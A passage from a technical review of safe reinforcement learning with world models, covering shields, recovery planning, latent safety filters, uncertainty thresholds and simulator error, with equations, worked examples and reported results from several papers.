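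A shield that relies on an untrained model can also stop the agent from learning. If the labelling network initially classifies every state as unsafe, the agent can't explore or collect the data that would correct the network. He et al. therefore start training with the shield off. In their grid-world test, they introduced it gradually after ten episodes and left it on permanently after thirty.

The grid world has forbidden squares, and its layout either stays fixed or changes with each episode. A second test, Cliff Driver, rewards a car more the closer it gets to the edge of a cliff, and the car's controls sometimes stick. The table shows the number of violations during training, averaged over five runs.

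| Test | No shield | Latent shield | Shield using the real simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | 2,306 | 1,262 | 0 |
| Changing grid | 15,309 | 14,018 | 0 |
| Cliff, controls stick 10% of the time | 90 | 58 | 24 |
| Cliff, controls stick 50% of the time | 158 | 92 | 80 |

On the changing grid, the latent shield prevented only 8 per cent of the violations during training. The finished agent committed 4.5 violations per test episode, against 33.7 without a shield, so the shield became useful only after most of the harm had happened. He and colleagues accept that the agent has to visit unsafe states to learn what they are, unless someone trains the model beforehand. The agent with the perfect shield never entered a forbidden square, but its world model made worse predictions. He and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the model had no examples of unsafe states to learn from.

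*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) builds a similar shield on DreamerV3. The shield simulates 512 rollouts of 15 steps and uses safety critics to extend the check to 30 steps. When it rejects an action, a backup policy trained only to reduce cost takes over.

They tested it on five Atari games with rules such as not crashing the car or not running out of oxygen. Over ten million steps, the shielded agent broke the rules less often than plain DreamerV3 in every game, with reductions from 21 per cent in Enduro to 97 per cent in Kung Fu Master. A version of DreamerV3 with the augmented Lagrangian broke them more often than the shielded agent in all five games, and more often than plain DreamerV3 in two. But each agent had only one run per game, and in Enduro a model-free agent with no safety measures crashed less often than the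 shielded one. Playing safely also tended to raise scores in these games. In Seaquest, the shielded agent's best score was 145,550, compared with 4,860 for plain DreamerV3. The results are therefore little help in estimating how much reward an agent would lose by using a shield when safety and reward conflict.

Both of these shielded agents continue to train their world model and policies on the data they collect under the shield.

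### How many rollouts a check needs

In Cliff Driver, the latent shield simulates ten rollouts and rejects an action if more than 15 per cent of them, meaning at least two, are unsafe. An action with a 30 per cent chance of a violation in each rollout would still pass about 15 per cent of the time, because ten rollouts sometimes include fewer than two unsafe ones.

Goodall and Belardinelli calculate how many rollouts would make such errors rare. Let p be the true share of the model's rollouts that contain a violation and p̂ the share among m sampled rollouts. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples, limits the chance that the two differ by ε or more:

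$$P(|\hat p-p|\ge\varepsilon)\le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

If this chance must be at most δ, then 2e^(−2mε²) must be at most δ. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$m\ge\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

Estimating the probability to within 0.05 with 99 per cent confidence means setting ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, which requires ln(200)/0.005 ≈ 1,060 rollouts. Raising the confidence to 99.9 per cent requires only 43 per cent more rollouts, but halving the margin of error requires four times as many.

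The shield must also allow for error in its estimate. Goodall and Belardinelli accept a 10 per cent chance of a violation within the look-ahead period and set the error margin, ε, to 0.09. An action therefore passes only if its estimated chance of a violation is at most 1 per cent, which means no more than five of the 512 rollouts may contain one.

An error of 0.05 is far too large if the acceptable risk is one in a thousand. The formula would require about 2.6 million rollouts to estimate a probability within 0.001. The shield could use a stricter test that needs fewer rollouts, simulating 4,600 and rejecting the action if even one contained a violation. If the true risk were one in a thousand, the chance of seeing no violation in 4,600 rollouts would be about 1 per cent. Running that many rollouts for each decision is still a lot of computation for a car that makes ten decisions a second.

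All these figures cover only sampling error, which is how well the sample represents the model. Even a million rollouts from a model that omits the pedestrian will all be free of collisions. Goodall and Belardinelli prove a second bound for learned models, which requires four times as many rollouts, or 4,239 in the example. Their own 512 rollouts give more than 99.9 per cent confidence under the simple bound and about 75 per cent under the bound for learned models.

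Even that holds only if the model is accurate enough in every state. For an error of ε over n steps, the differences between the model's probabilities for the next state and the true ones may total no more than ε/n at each step. With an error of 0.05 and 15 steps, that limit is 0.0033. Goodall and Belardinelli give a formula for how much data would ensure this accuracy in small, countable problems. For a grid world with four moves, it requires more than 11 million trials of each move to be 99 per cent sure about a single square. This is a conservative estimate, and a model may need much less data in practice. Goodall and Belardinelli call the accuracy assumption "quite strong" and suggest that it may be needed only in the states that matter for safety.

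The checker can also share the policy's errors, and running more rollouts can't fix this. In both agents, the policy trains on rollouts from the same world model that later checks its actions. If the model wrongly predicts that a shortcut is clear, the policy learns to take the shortcut and the checker approves it. Wang and colleagues note that a model's evaluation of a policy is more useful when the model is independent of the system it evaluates, and warn that shared data and representations can make both fail together. Designers could reduce this risk by training the checker's model separately, though two models trained on the same data may still share mistakes.

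### Keeping a way back

These shields check what would happen if the task policy carried on, but not whether the backup policy could still prevent an accident. In Recovery RL, most violations happened after the recovery policy had taken over. SafeMPC, introduced by Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (2018), takes an action only if it can also find a plan that leads back to a known safe region.

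The designers have to supply that region and a backup controller that keeps the system inside it. For a car, Koller and colleagues suggest a small area around the centre of the lane at low speed. The designers also supply a rough physical model, and a Gaussian process learns how the real system differs from it.

SafeMPC predicts a whole region of possible states at each step instead of a single state. Each region R_t is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with as many dimensions as the state. To calculate the next one, the planner moves the ellipsoid according to the model and enlarges it to cover both the Gaussian process's uncertainty and the error from treating the dynamics as a straight line over a short distance. A plan of T steps is acceptable if

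$$R_t\subset\mathcal{X}\ \text{ for } t=1,\dots,T-1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_T\subset\mathcal{X}_{\text{safe}},$$

where 𝒳 contains all permitted states and 𝒳_safe is the safe region. The control actions must stay within their limits too. The ellipsoids would soon become uselessly large if every action were fixed in advance, so each step of the plan includes a rule for correcting deviations, much as a driver steers back towards the middle of the lane.

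The agent carries out only the first step and then looks for a new plan. If it can't find one, it follows the rest of the old plan back to the safe region, where the backup controller takes over. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second with a pedestrian 14 metres ahead, and the model predicts only that braking will slow the car by 4 to 6 metres per second every second. In the worst case, the car needs 12.5 metres to stop. It may keep its speed for another tenth of a second, because it would cover one metre and still stop within 13.5 metres. The pedestrian is then 13 metres away. If the car waited again, it could hit the pedestrian, so it follows its old plan and brakes.

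This reasoning applies at every step, and Koller and colleagues use it to prove that, with high probability, the system stays within its limits for its entire operation. The agent can also become less cautious as it gains experience, without becoming less safe. If a few stops show that braking always slows the car by at least 4.8 metres per second each second, its worst-case stopping distance falls to 10.4 metres, and it can safely wait longer before braking.

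The proof relies on the same assumptions about the kernel and the bound on complexity as other Gaussian-process guarantees. In their experiments, Koller and colleagues fixed the width of the uncertainty range at two standard deviations because the theoretical width can be too cautious, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover those tests.

Those tests used only a simulated pendulum, which the agent had to keep from falling while learning as much as possible about its motion. The pendulum's motor is too weak to bring it back up once it leans too far. The safe region was a cautious estimate based on the pendulum's true dynamics, which designers of a real system wouldn't know exactly. The agent began with 25 observations from inside that region.

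Koller and colleagues compared plans of one to five steps. With one step, the agent could barely leave the safe region and soon stopped learning. Four steps worked best. With five, the predicted range of final states became so wide early on that fewer actions passed the test, and exploration slowed. They suggest lengthening the plans as the model improves. The agent also learned much more when it planned a separate exploration path that shared only its first action with the path back to safety, except when the path back was limited to one step.

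### Recognising when it is too late

Planning a way back before every action is slow, and ellipsoids are impractical for camera images. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) do most of the computation in advance by training a function that estimates whether failure can still be avoided. They call the result a latent safety filter.

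The method starts with a classifier ℓ(z), which is negative when a latent state z shows a failure. People train it by labelling images, so the failure can be something that is easy to see but hard to write as a formula, such as spilled sweets. A value function V then satisfies

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}.$$

Like the reachability critic described earlier, V measures the worst moment ahead, but with the sign reversed. The maximum means that the robot acts as well as it can to avoid failure. If V is negative, the robot is already in a failure state or the model predicts that it can't avoid one. The robot learns V and a matching safety policy from imagined rollouts. At run time, the filter uses the world model to predict the state one step ahead. It allows the proposed action if V is high enough in that state, and otherwise the safety policy acts. The filter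 doesn't have to sample hundreds of long rollouts, because V summarises what can happen later.

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car that had to steer around an obstacle, a problem for which an exact answer is available. Working from images, the filter wrongly classified 0.3 per cent of all states as safe and 2.1 per cent as unsafe. Its safety policy escaped from 240 of 250 states where escape was possible, compared with 246 for a filter with access to the true state and dynamics. When they trained the world model on data without right turns, the filter became more cautious, treating states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision.

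The second test was to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. The robot could touch and tilt the red blocks, so a simple rule against contact wouldn't work. In one recorded failure, the filter predicted at step 14 that the red blocks would fall, and they had fallen by step 28. The table shows the results of 50 trials with and without a filter. The SQRL filters used the same world model and failure classifier.

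| Method | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

With the stricter SQRL filter, the robot toppled blocks in only one more trial than with the latent safety filter, but it rarely completed the task. The latent safety filter's main advantage here is fewer false alarms. It still let the robot topple a block in one trial out of five.

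In the third test, a real robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. One policy was trained on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was secretly sealed, so it learned a movement that spills sweets from an open bag. Over 15 successful grasps with the filter and 15 without, the filter reduced the number of spills by 63.6 per cent, which is consistent with a fall from 11 to 4. Without the filter, the arm often spilled about 85 per cent of the bag, but with it, all but one of the spills lost less than 5 per cent. A better policy dropped only one sweet across all its runs with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it. The filter also corrected the movements of a person controlling the arm remotely, checking them 15 times a second.

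These filters don't learn during use. For the real arm, Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model beforehand on 1,300 recordings, including 150 demonstrations of deliberately spilling sweets. The filter needed no more accidents after that, but it protects against spills because its training data included examples of them. The researchers promise only that the robot will try its hardest to avoid failure "*in its representation of the world*".

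### Treating the unfamiliar as a failure

The missing right turns made the filter too cautious, but missing data can also make it overconfident. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car whose world model has no data about entering one of two danger zones. When the model imagines the car driving into that zone, the imagined car jumps to a safe place. A filter trained on such rollouts learns that driving into the zone is harmless.

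Their filter, UNISafe, adds the model's epistemic uncertainty u to the latent state and treats high uncertainty as another kind of failure. The new failure measure is

$$\tilde\ell(z,u)=\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\varepsilon-u)\},$$

where ε is the highest uncertainty allowed and κ is a positive scaling factor. The measure becomes negative if the classifier recognises a failure or if u exceeds ε. The rest of the calculation stays the same, so the filter also learns to avoid states from which the robot can't help entering unfamiliar territory.

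The uncertainty has to come from the state and action before the jump, because the predicted state after it looks normal and testing that state alone would not reveal a problem. Seo and colleagues train an ensemble of networks to predict the next latent state. They measure the spread of the pooled prediction and subtract the average spread of the individual predictions, which leaves only the epistemic uncertainty.

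The threshold ε is set with conformal prediction, which uses held-out recordings to choose a limit with a known error rate. If the recordings resemble the training data, the filter will classify familiar transitions as familiar at least, say, 95 per cent of the time. This controls false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the filter will detect unfamiliar transitions, because the held-out recordings contain none. The networks could still make similar wrong predictions about an unfamiliar transition, and the filter would then miss it.

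Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe in simulation and on a real robot arm. In one test, a person used the arm to play Jenga, where players remove blocks from a tower without making it fall. The tower can fall in far more ways than any set of recordings could include. The researchers report that the filter detected risky situations early and chose safe, familiar actions.

UNISafe's approach suits a robot that has finished learning better than one that still needs to explore, because it keeps the robot away from the places where an exploration bonus would send it. SafeMPC, by contrast, lets the agent try an uncertain action as long as it can still get back to safety. SOOPER also leaves room for exploration, switching to a cautious policy only when its pessimistic estimate of cost gets too high.

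### What the policy learns from being overruled

A checker can keep a robot safe and still prevent it from making progress on its task. In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) applied their shield to Safety Gym and found that rewards varied widely between episodes. They think the task policy and the shield were working against each other. The policy would head for the goal through a hazard, the shield would brake, and the policy would try the same route again. Because the policy was trained only on reward, it had no incentive to go around the hazard.

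The policy therefore needs to learn from the checker's decisions. He and colleagues replace the reward with a penalty whenever their shield intervenes. This discourages dangerous proposals, but it also penalises safe ones that the shield blocks by mistake. Goodall and Belardinelli instead subtract the predicted cost of the task policy's own behaviour from its reward during training. In a more elaborate version, an imagined rollout that breaks the safety rule also contributes very little of its reward, so the policy gains little from a high-reward route through a hazard.

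The table compares two methods, the simple penalty combined with the shield and DreamerV3 with an augmented Lagrangian. Training lasted 1.5 million frames for the "Point, Goal 2" task and one million for the other tasks, with five runs each.

| Task | Shield: reward | Shield: violations in training | Lagrangian: reward | Lagrangian: violations in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal 1 | 17.3 | 9,354 | 19.2 | 24,996 |
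| Point, Goal 2 | 10.6 | 29,720 | 15.8 | 52,157 |
| Car, Goal 1 | 8.9 | 11,423 | 11.2 | 28,639 |

The shield cut violations during training by 43 to 63 per cent, but it also reduced reward by 10 to 33 per cent. The robot still had between 9 and 20 violations per thousand frames. In a longer run of ten million frames, the agent with the simple penalty became unstable, while the agents with more elaborate penalties were steadier.

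In *Learn With Imagination*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) claim to avoid all violations during training. Their algorithm, S-3PO, uses a safety monitor to correct dangerous actions before the robot carries them out. It then assigns the policy an "imaginary" cost for the violation that the uncorrected action would have caused, so the policy learns to avoid the danger as if the violation had happened. Without this cost, the policy might keep proposing dangerous actions and relying on the monitor to correct them.

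Sun and colleagues report zero violations during training on complex simulated robots, and better results than existing methods. Their monitor needs black-box dynamics, meaning that it can predict where an action leads without knowing the equations behind it. If those predictions are accurate, as they would be from a simulator, zero violations are plausible, as He and colleagues' perfect shield also showed in the grid world, but a model that is still learning could not guarantee them.

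### Agents that predict what a click will do

Software agents that use websites face a similar problem. An agent can usually go back after clicking a link, but it may not be able to undo a payment or a sent message. Since 2024, researchers have built web agents in which a language model predicts the result of an action before the agent takes it.

WebDreamer, by Yu Gu and colleagues, prompts a language model to describe the probable outcome of each of several possible actions. The model then scores how far each outcome would advance the task, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. In *Web Agents with World Models*, also from 2024, Hyungjoo Chae and colleagues trained a separate model on recorded web interactions to describe what an action would change on the page. They pointed out that language models often fail to foresee the results of their actions, and gave the example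 of an agent that repeatedly buys a non-refundable plane ticket.

Both agents use predictions only to choose among actions, and they don't update their policy from the results as a reinforcement learner does. Their main tests measured how many tasks the agents completed, not how many harmful actions they avoided. A higher completion rate doesn't show that an agent is safer, because an agent can buy the right ticket and still accept terms its user would have refused.

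Sampled checks have the same limits here. Asking a language model the same question many times reduces the randomness in its answers, but if the model wrongly predicts that an order can be cancelled, most of the answers will repeat the mistake. Following SafeMPC's rule would be safer where practical. The agent could save a message as a draft or put a ticket in the basket, and take the final step only with a person's approval. Wang and colleagues identify tool permissions as one place where a prediction can come to determine what a software agent does. A wrong prediction about a payment page does much less damage if the agent isn't allowed to make payments.

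## What must be known before the first real trial

The most reliable checks on an agent's actions depended on knowledge that people had supplied beforehand. SafeMPC started with a safe region and a backup controller, and the filter for the open bag of Skittles was trained on 150 deliberate spills. Without such help, an agent needs data about danger to train a model that recognises it, but can't collect that data safely until it has such a model.

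### Two worlds with the same past

Suppose an agent learning to drive has only braked gently. In world A, the brakes also work when the agent presses them hard. In world B, pressing them hard bursts a weak brake line, and the car can't stop. The agent's records so far are the same in both worlds.

The agent builds its world model from those records, so in A and B it builds the same model, imagines the same rollouts and estimates the same uncertainty. Imagining more hard stops would add no information. If some networks in an ensemble predicted a burst brake line and others didn't, that would be a good reason not to brake hard, but it wouldn't show which world the car is in. Finding that out takes new evidence, such as a mechanic's inspection.

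Let p be the probability that the agent ever brakes hard. The two worlds look the same to the agent until it brakes hard, so p is the same in both. If the designers want the chance of a fatal accident to be at most 1 per cent in every world that fits the data, p can be at most 1 per cent. In world A, the agent then has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever finding out that its brakes are good.

The problem is worst before the agent has any data, because each action is fatal in some possible world. An agent that can accelerate, brake or do neither must choose at least one of these with probability at least one third. In a world where that action is fatal, the agent's first step has at least a one in three chance of killing someone.

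Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues also say, in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), that safe learning is impossible without further assumptions. They note that if a system can change abruptly, even a slight change in the policy can lead to drastically different behaviour. They therefore assume that the dynamics are Lipschitz continuous, which means that a change in the state or action changes the result by at most a fixed multiple of that change.

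Suppose that turning the steering wheel by 1 degree moves a car 0.2 metres sideways in a second, and that the edge of the lane is 1 metre away. If each further degree can add at most 0.3 metres, any angle up to 3.6 degrees is safe. The agent can try 3 degrees, and if the car moves only 0.5 metres, the safe range grows to 4.6 degrees. But the agent could rule out leaving the lane at 3 degrees only because it assumed the 0.3-metre limit. If the true limit is 0.6 metres per degree, 3 degrees could move the car 1.4 metres.

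### A region the system can always return to

Berkenkamp and colleagues turn this reasoning into a learning algorithm. The designers supply a rough physical model, the smoothness constants and a first policy that is safe in some small region. They also need a calibrated model and a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, like the height of a ball above the bottom of a bowl. If the policy lowers v at every step from every state where v is at most some constant c, the system stays in that set of states and eventually settles at the target.

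The algorithm checks this condition on a grid of states. In simplified form, each grid state x must satisfy

$$v(\mu(x))+L_v\,\beta\,\sigma(x)\;<\;v(x)-L_\Delta\,\tau,\qquad L_\Delta=L_vL_f(L_\pi+1)+L_v .$$

The left-hand side is the highest plausible value of v after one step, where μ is the predicted next state and βσ is the width of the uncertainty range. The constants L_v, L_f and L_π limit how quickly v, the dynamics and the policy can change. The term L_Δτ is a safety margin for the states between grid points, where τ is the greatest distance from any state to the nearest grid point.

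With all three constants at 1 and τ at 0.01, the margin is 0.03. A state where v is 0.50 now, the model predicts 0.40 after one step, and βσ is 0.08 fails the check, because 0.40 + 0.08 is more than 0.50 − 0.03. If more data reduces βσ to 0.05, the state passes. The agent collects that data inside the region it has already verified, then recalculates the policy and the region.

As in SafeMPC, the learned model corrects errors in the rough physical model, but the method still relies on the constants being right. If L_f were really 3, the margin should be 0.07 and the state that passed should have failed, but the agent would accept it and might discover the mistake only after leaving the safe region. Berkenkamp and colleagues used the algorithm to train a neural-network policy on a simulated pendulum, and the pendulum never fell. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show what happens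 when the constants are wrong.

CERL, SOOPER and the method in *ACTSAFE* also start from supplied knowledge, such as a safe policy or a bound on the complexity of the dynamics. Most methods are given the cost function too, either as an engineer's list of unsafe states or as a number that the simulator returns at every step.

### Starting with random actions

SafeDreamer (Huang and colleagues) and SMBPO (Thomas and colleagues) start without a safe policy. In both published algorithms, the agent collects its first dataset by acting at random, and neither algorithm specifies how long this phase should last.

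The world model can't prevent accidents at this stage because it has no data to learn from. Accidents are harmless in a simulator, but Berkenkamp and colleagues say that random exploratory actions in a self-driving car would almost certainly cause a crash.

Claims of safe learning for these agents therefore apply only after the random phase. SafeDreamer claims safe behavior "from the beginning of training", which can't be true if the beginning includes the random steps. A fair count of the harm done during learning would include harm from those steps, from ITES's 30,000 random steps, and from the 200,000 warm-up steps in *ACTSAFE*. On a real road, designers would have to replace this phase with knowledge from another source.

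### Recordings followed by cautious practice

Recordings can provide the first data. *FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) adapts SafeDreamer to learn first from a fixed set of recordings and then from practice in the environment.

While it learns from recordings, the agent bases its value estimates on recorded actions so that it doesn't overrate untried ones. It also estimates u, the probability of avoiding a violation from each state. The training objective weights reward by u and avoiding violations by 1 − u, so the agent concentrates on the task when it is probably safe and on escaping when it probably isn't.

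When practice begins, FOSP keeps the old policy unchanged and trains a new one beside it. Both propose an action at every step. Each proposal gets a score Q̃, its estimated future reward minus its estimated future cost, with both scaled by their maximum possible values. The agent takes the old policy's proposal with probability

$$\frac{e^{\tilde Q_{\text{old}}/\alpha}}{e^{\tilde Q_{\text{old}}/\alpha}+e^{\tilde Q_{\text{new}}/\alpha}} .$$

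If α is 0.1 and the scores are 0.6 for the old policy and 0.5 for the new one, the agent follows the old policy 73 per cent of the time. If the new policy's proposal scores only 0.2, the agent still takes it about 2 per cent of the time. The old policy therefore influences what the agent does in practice but can't rule out a dangerous action.

FOSP's simulated tests used 600 recordings per task, 200 each from a random policy, a trained SafeDreamer agent (the safe policy) and a DreamerV3 agent trained on the task for 1.5 million steps (the unsafe policy). FOSP could learn from the accidents in these recordings without having them itself, but other agents had already had them.

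After practice, FOSP's cost averaged 0.54 per episode over five Safety-Gymnasium tasks. SafeDreamer averaged 1.01 with the same recordings as FOSP, and a version of SafeDreamer that used its planner averaged 1.77 when it learned only by acting. The recordings may therefore explain part of FOSP's advantage over ordinary training.

The recordings have to include enough unsafe behaviour. When Cao and colleagues used mostly safe recordings, the agent earned high rewards but often broke the safety limits. With mostly unsafe recordings, it became too cautious to explore. They attribute both problems to a world model that can't predict safety violations accurately from unbalanced data. A company that has recorded only careful driving would therefore lack some of the data this method needs, although people could supply some of it by labelling imagined accidents, as in ReQueST.

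Cao and colleagues also tested tasks that didn't match the recordings. A person steered a real robot arm towards a target 200 times, and the arm hit an obstacle in 50 of those recordings. The trained agent then faced new obstacle shapes, a new target shape or more obstacles. In one of these tasks, the arm hit an obstacle in 50 per cent of tests before practice, 40 per cent during practice and 20 per cent afterwards. In another, the figures were 60, 40 and 20 per cent.

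Each percentage comes from only 20 tests, but the arm clearly became safer through practice and had many collisions in the process. These figures contradict the paper's introduction, which says that FOSP moves from recordings to practice without violating constraints.

### A simulator that is slightly wrong

A simulator can also absorb the early accidents, but even a very accurate one doesn't guarantee a safe policy. As and colleagues prove this with a small example in *SPiDR*. The agent makes one choice and then stays forever either in a state with reward and cost or in a state with neither. With a simulator error of one percentage point, the example looks like this:

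| Action | Chance of the costly state in the simulator | Chance in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 51% | 52% |
| Cautious | 50% | 51% |

The budget allows a 51 per cent chance of the costly state. The agent chooses the bold action because it earns more and stays within the budget in the simulator, but in reality the action exceeds the budget. Any smaller error causes the same failure if the budget is set to match. An agent given an error bound of one percentage point could add that point to each estimate, and would then reject the bold action and accept the cautious one.

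SPiDR can't measure this error, because the agent has no data from the real environment. Its penalty relies instead on v, the disagreement among n simulators. As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the largest distance between a simulator's predictions and reality is at most

$$C_1\,v+C_2\,\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{C_3}{n}}+\frac{C_4}{n}.$$

The C's depend on the problem and, weakly, on n. ε is an assumed limit on how much reality differs from the average simulator. Running more simulators shrinks the last two terms but leaves ε unchanged, so the designers must justify that limit in some other way.

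The researchers tested SPiDR with simulators that were wrong in ways the agent hadn't seen. In one task, a race car trained with a simplified model of its motion and then drove in a simulation that included tyre forces and a detailed motor. In the other five, they changed a physical property, such as a mass or the strength of a motor, that had not varied in training. SPiDR stayed within the limit in all six tasks. Agents trained in varied simulators without the penalty broke the limit in all six. For the race car, varying the throttle setting over a range four times as wide didn't fix this.

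On real robots, the result also depends on the penalty weight λ. As and colleagues recommend starting with a large λ and lowering it between real runs until the real cost is close to the budget. The first run is safe only if the initial λ is large enough. They suggest choosing it from experience of how accurate the simulator is, so the designers still need to know roughly how wrong the simulator might be. Setting the training budget to zero was not enough to keep the real race car within its limit.

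### Knowledge from large pretrained models

Models trained on huge collections of images, text or video may already contain some of the missing knowledge. *VLM-SAFE* uses a vision-language model, which can interpret images and answer questions about them, to rate driving situations from 0 (critical) to 1 (ideal). Each rating is based on a recorded picture from the car's front camera and the car's speed. The world model then learns to predict these ratings for imagined states. The policy pursues reward more strongly when the rating is higher, and a separate penalty on cost still applies.

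The paper gives the example of a stopped school bus with children crossing the road. Even if no recording shows a child being hit, a vision-language model can recognise the danger, so the driving agent can learn to brake.

If the vision-language model rates a dangerous scene as safe, the world model learns to repeat the mistake. The cost penalty might compensate, but only if the recordings include costs for similar scenes. The agent doesn't drive during training, so no new experience can correct the rating. *VLM-SAFE* reports that its agent handled changes in traffic density better than competing methods, but that result concerns unfamiliar traffic and provides little evidence about the effect of wrong ratings.

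*SafeDojo* instead predicts motion with a pretrained model, the large video generator Wan 2.2, which it fine-tunes to show what a robot's actions would do. The fine-tuning uses 1,500 simulated recordings for each of four groups of tasks, and half of the recordings contain collisions. The same recordings train a safety head to estimate the probability of touching an obstacle at each of the next eight steps. The real-robot data consists of only 50 collision-free demonstrations per task, so nobody had to make the robot collide with anything to collect it.

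In the training layouts, where obstacles stood near the target object, SafeDojo completed 53.25 per cent of simulated tasks without a collision, compared with 45.00 per cent for the next best method. It had almost no advantage in layouts it had not trained on, where the obstacles were further away but in the robot's path. There it completed 49.62 per cent, compared with 49.50 per cent for the next best method.

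On data it had not trained on, the safety head rated a step with a collision as riskier than a safe step 91 to 97 per cent of the time. But its labels record only whether the robot touched an obstacle, so a light brush counts the same as a hard blow.

On real robots, SafeDojo completed 70 per cent of attempts without a collision, the best result in the comparison, though the number of trials was small. Its average predicted cost after training was 0.10, half the limit of 0.2. According to the paper, this doesn't establish that the robot meets its safety constraint in real use.

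## Where predicted safety and actual safety come apart

The same error in a world model can be harmless in one situation and dangerous in another. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second needs 10 metres to stop, but its model predicts 9.7. If a pedestrian is 14 metres ahead, the car can safely wait another tenth of a second before braking, because it will still have 13 metres left. If the pedestrian is 10.8 metres ahead, the same delay leaves 9.8 metres. The model predicts that this is enough, so the car waits and hits the pedestrian.

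Wang and colleagues call an error decision-critical if it changes a choice that matters for safety. To test for this, they compare a reference model M with an altered or updated model M′:

$$\mathrm{DCE}(M,M')=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } G(M)\neq G(M')\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

G lists the safety-relevant results of planning with a model, such as which plans are acceptable, which one looks safest, and which action the agent takes. In the example, the 0.3-metre error has a DCE of 0 at 14 metres and 1 at 10.8 metres.

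Wang and colleagues' survey of 163 works traces how an error leads to harm. A mistake in the agent's internal state changes the predicted outcomes, which change the predicted costs, the ranking of plans and finally the action. The result then enters the data for later training. An error can start at any of these points, so a collision doesn't prove the world model was wrong. The agent may have ignored a correct warning or braked too late. The survey also cites evidence that a model's one-step accuracy need not match how well an agent performs when it plans with that model.

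### The plan that looks safest

As the earlier example of 100 plans showed, a planner tends to choose plans whose cost its model underestimates. Researchers call this model exploitation. It requires no intent from the agent, and it gets worse as the planner compares more plans.

Suppose that n plans all have the same true cost c, and that the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. On average, the lowest estimate is

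$$c-m_n\sigma,$$

where m_n is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.5 for 10 plans, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. If the true cost is 40 and σ is 5, the safest-looking of 10 plans has a predicted cost of about 32. With 1,000 plans the figure is about 24, which meets a budget of 25. The larger search hasn't found a safer plan, because there isn't one.

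SafeDreamer's planner compares 525 action sequences in each round, so m_n is about 3. Many of the sequences are similar, so their errors are not independent and the effect is probably smaller. Plans also differ in true cost, so a search finds some that really are safer. If the true costs are normally distributed with the same spread as the errors, about half of the winning plan's apparent advantage is real.

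The effect is much worse when the model is less accurate for some plans than for others. Suppose that 990 plans are familiar, with a prediction error σ of 1, and 10 are unfamiliar, with a σ of 5. If all the plans are actually equally safe, the one that looks safest will be unfamiliar about 95 per cent of the time. The search therefore tends to pick the plans for which the model's predictions are least accurate.

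Latyshev and colleagues point out that constrained cross-entropy planning, the method SafeDreamer uses, assumes that its estimates are correct. The usual remedy is to penalize uncertainty, as CAP does. But the penalty works only if the uncertainty estimate is high where the model is wrong. Wang and colleagues cite cases where the estimate was too unreliable to help.

Another remedy is to estimate the chosen plan's cost again with a separate model. If the two models' errors are independent, the second estimate doesn't have the bias that the search introduced, but models trained on the same data are unlikely to have independent errors. Wang and colleagues recommend evaluating a fixed set of plans in both the learned model and an independent simulator, then counting how many the learned model wrongly rates as safe. They found no established version of this test. The test can't reveal a safe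 plan that the planner never considered.

### Networks that agree and are wrong

An ensemble detects an error only if its networks make different errors. Suppose five networks have learned a car's stopping distance at speeds of up to 10 metres per second. If the brakes slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, it needs 10 metres to stop from 10 metres per second and 40 metres to stop from 20, because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. If each network extends the end of the learned curve in a straight line, all five will predict about 30 metres at the higher speed. Because their predictions agree closely, the ensemble doesn't detect the error, and the car travels about 10 metres farther than predicted before it stops.

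Networks can also agree when the situation looks familiar but the environment has changed. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 recordings of a simulated car avoiding an obstacle. They then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The uncertainty measure that UNISafe uses stayed low throughout, and the car crashed. Seo and colleagues had acknowledged that UNISafe doesn't formally guarantee a failure rate of zero.

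Another filter, ACoFi, adjusts its caution by comparing two estimates of future safety, but it also failed to prevent a crash. Cao and Bansal explain that both estimates can depend on the same wrong model, so they may match even when both are wrong.

One safety filter measures its world model's error directly. At each step, the world model predicts the next latent state, and the encoder then computes a latent state from the real image. The error is the distance between the two. The filter draws a sphere around the model's next prediction, with a radius based on past errors, and evaluates safety at the worst state inside it. When a car drove in a slippery zone, the errors grew, the sphere expanded, and the filter steered the car away in time.

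The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, which aims to keep the share of errors outside the sphere at a chosen level α. After each step, it updates a working level α_t by

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\eta(\alpha-\text{err}_t),$$

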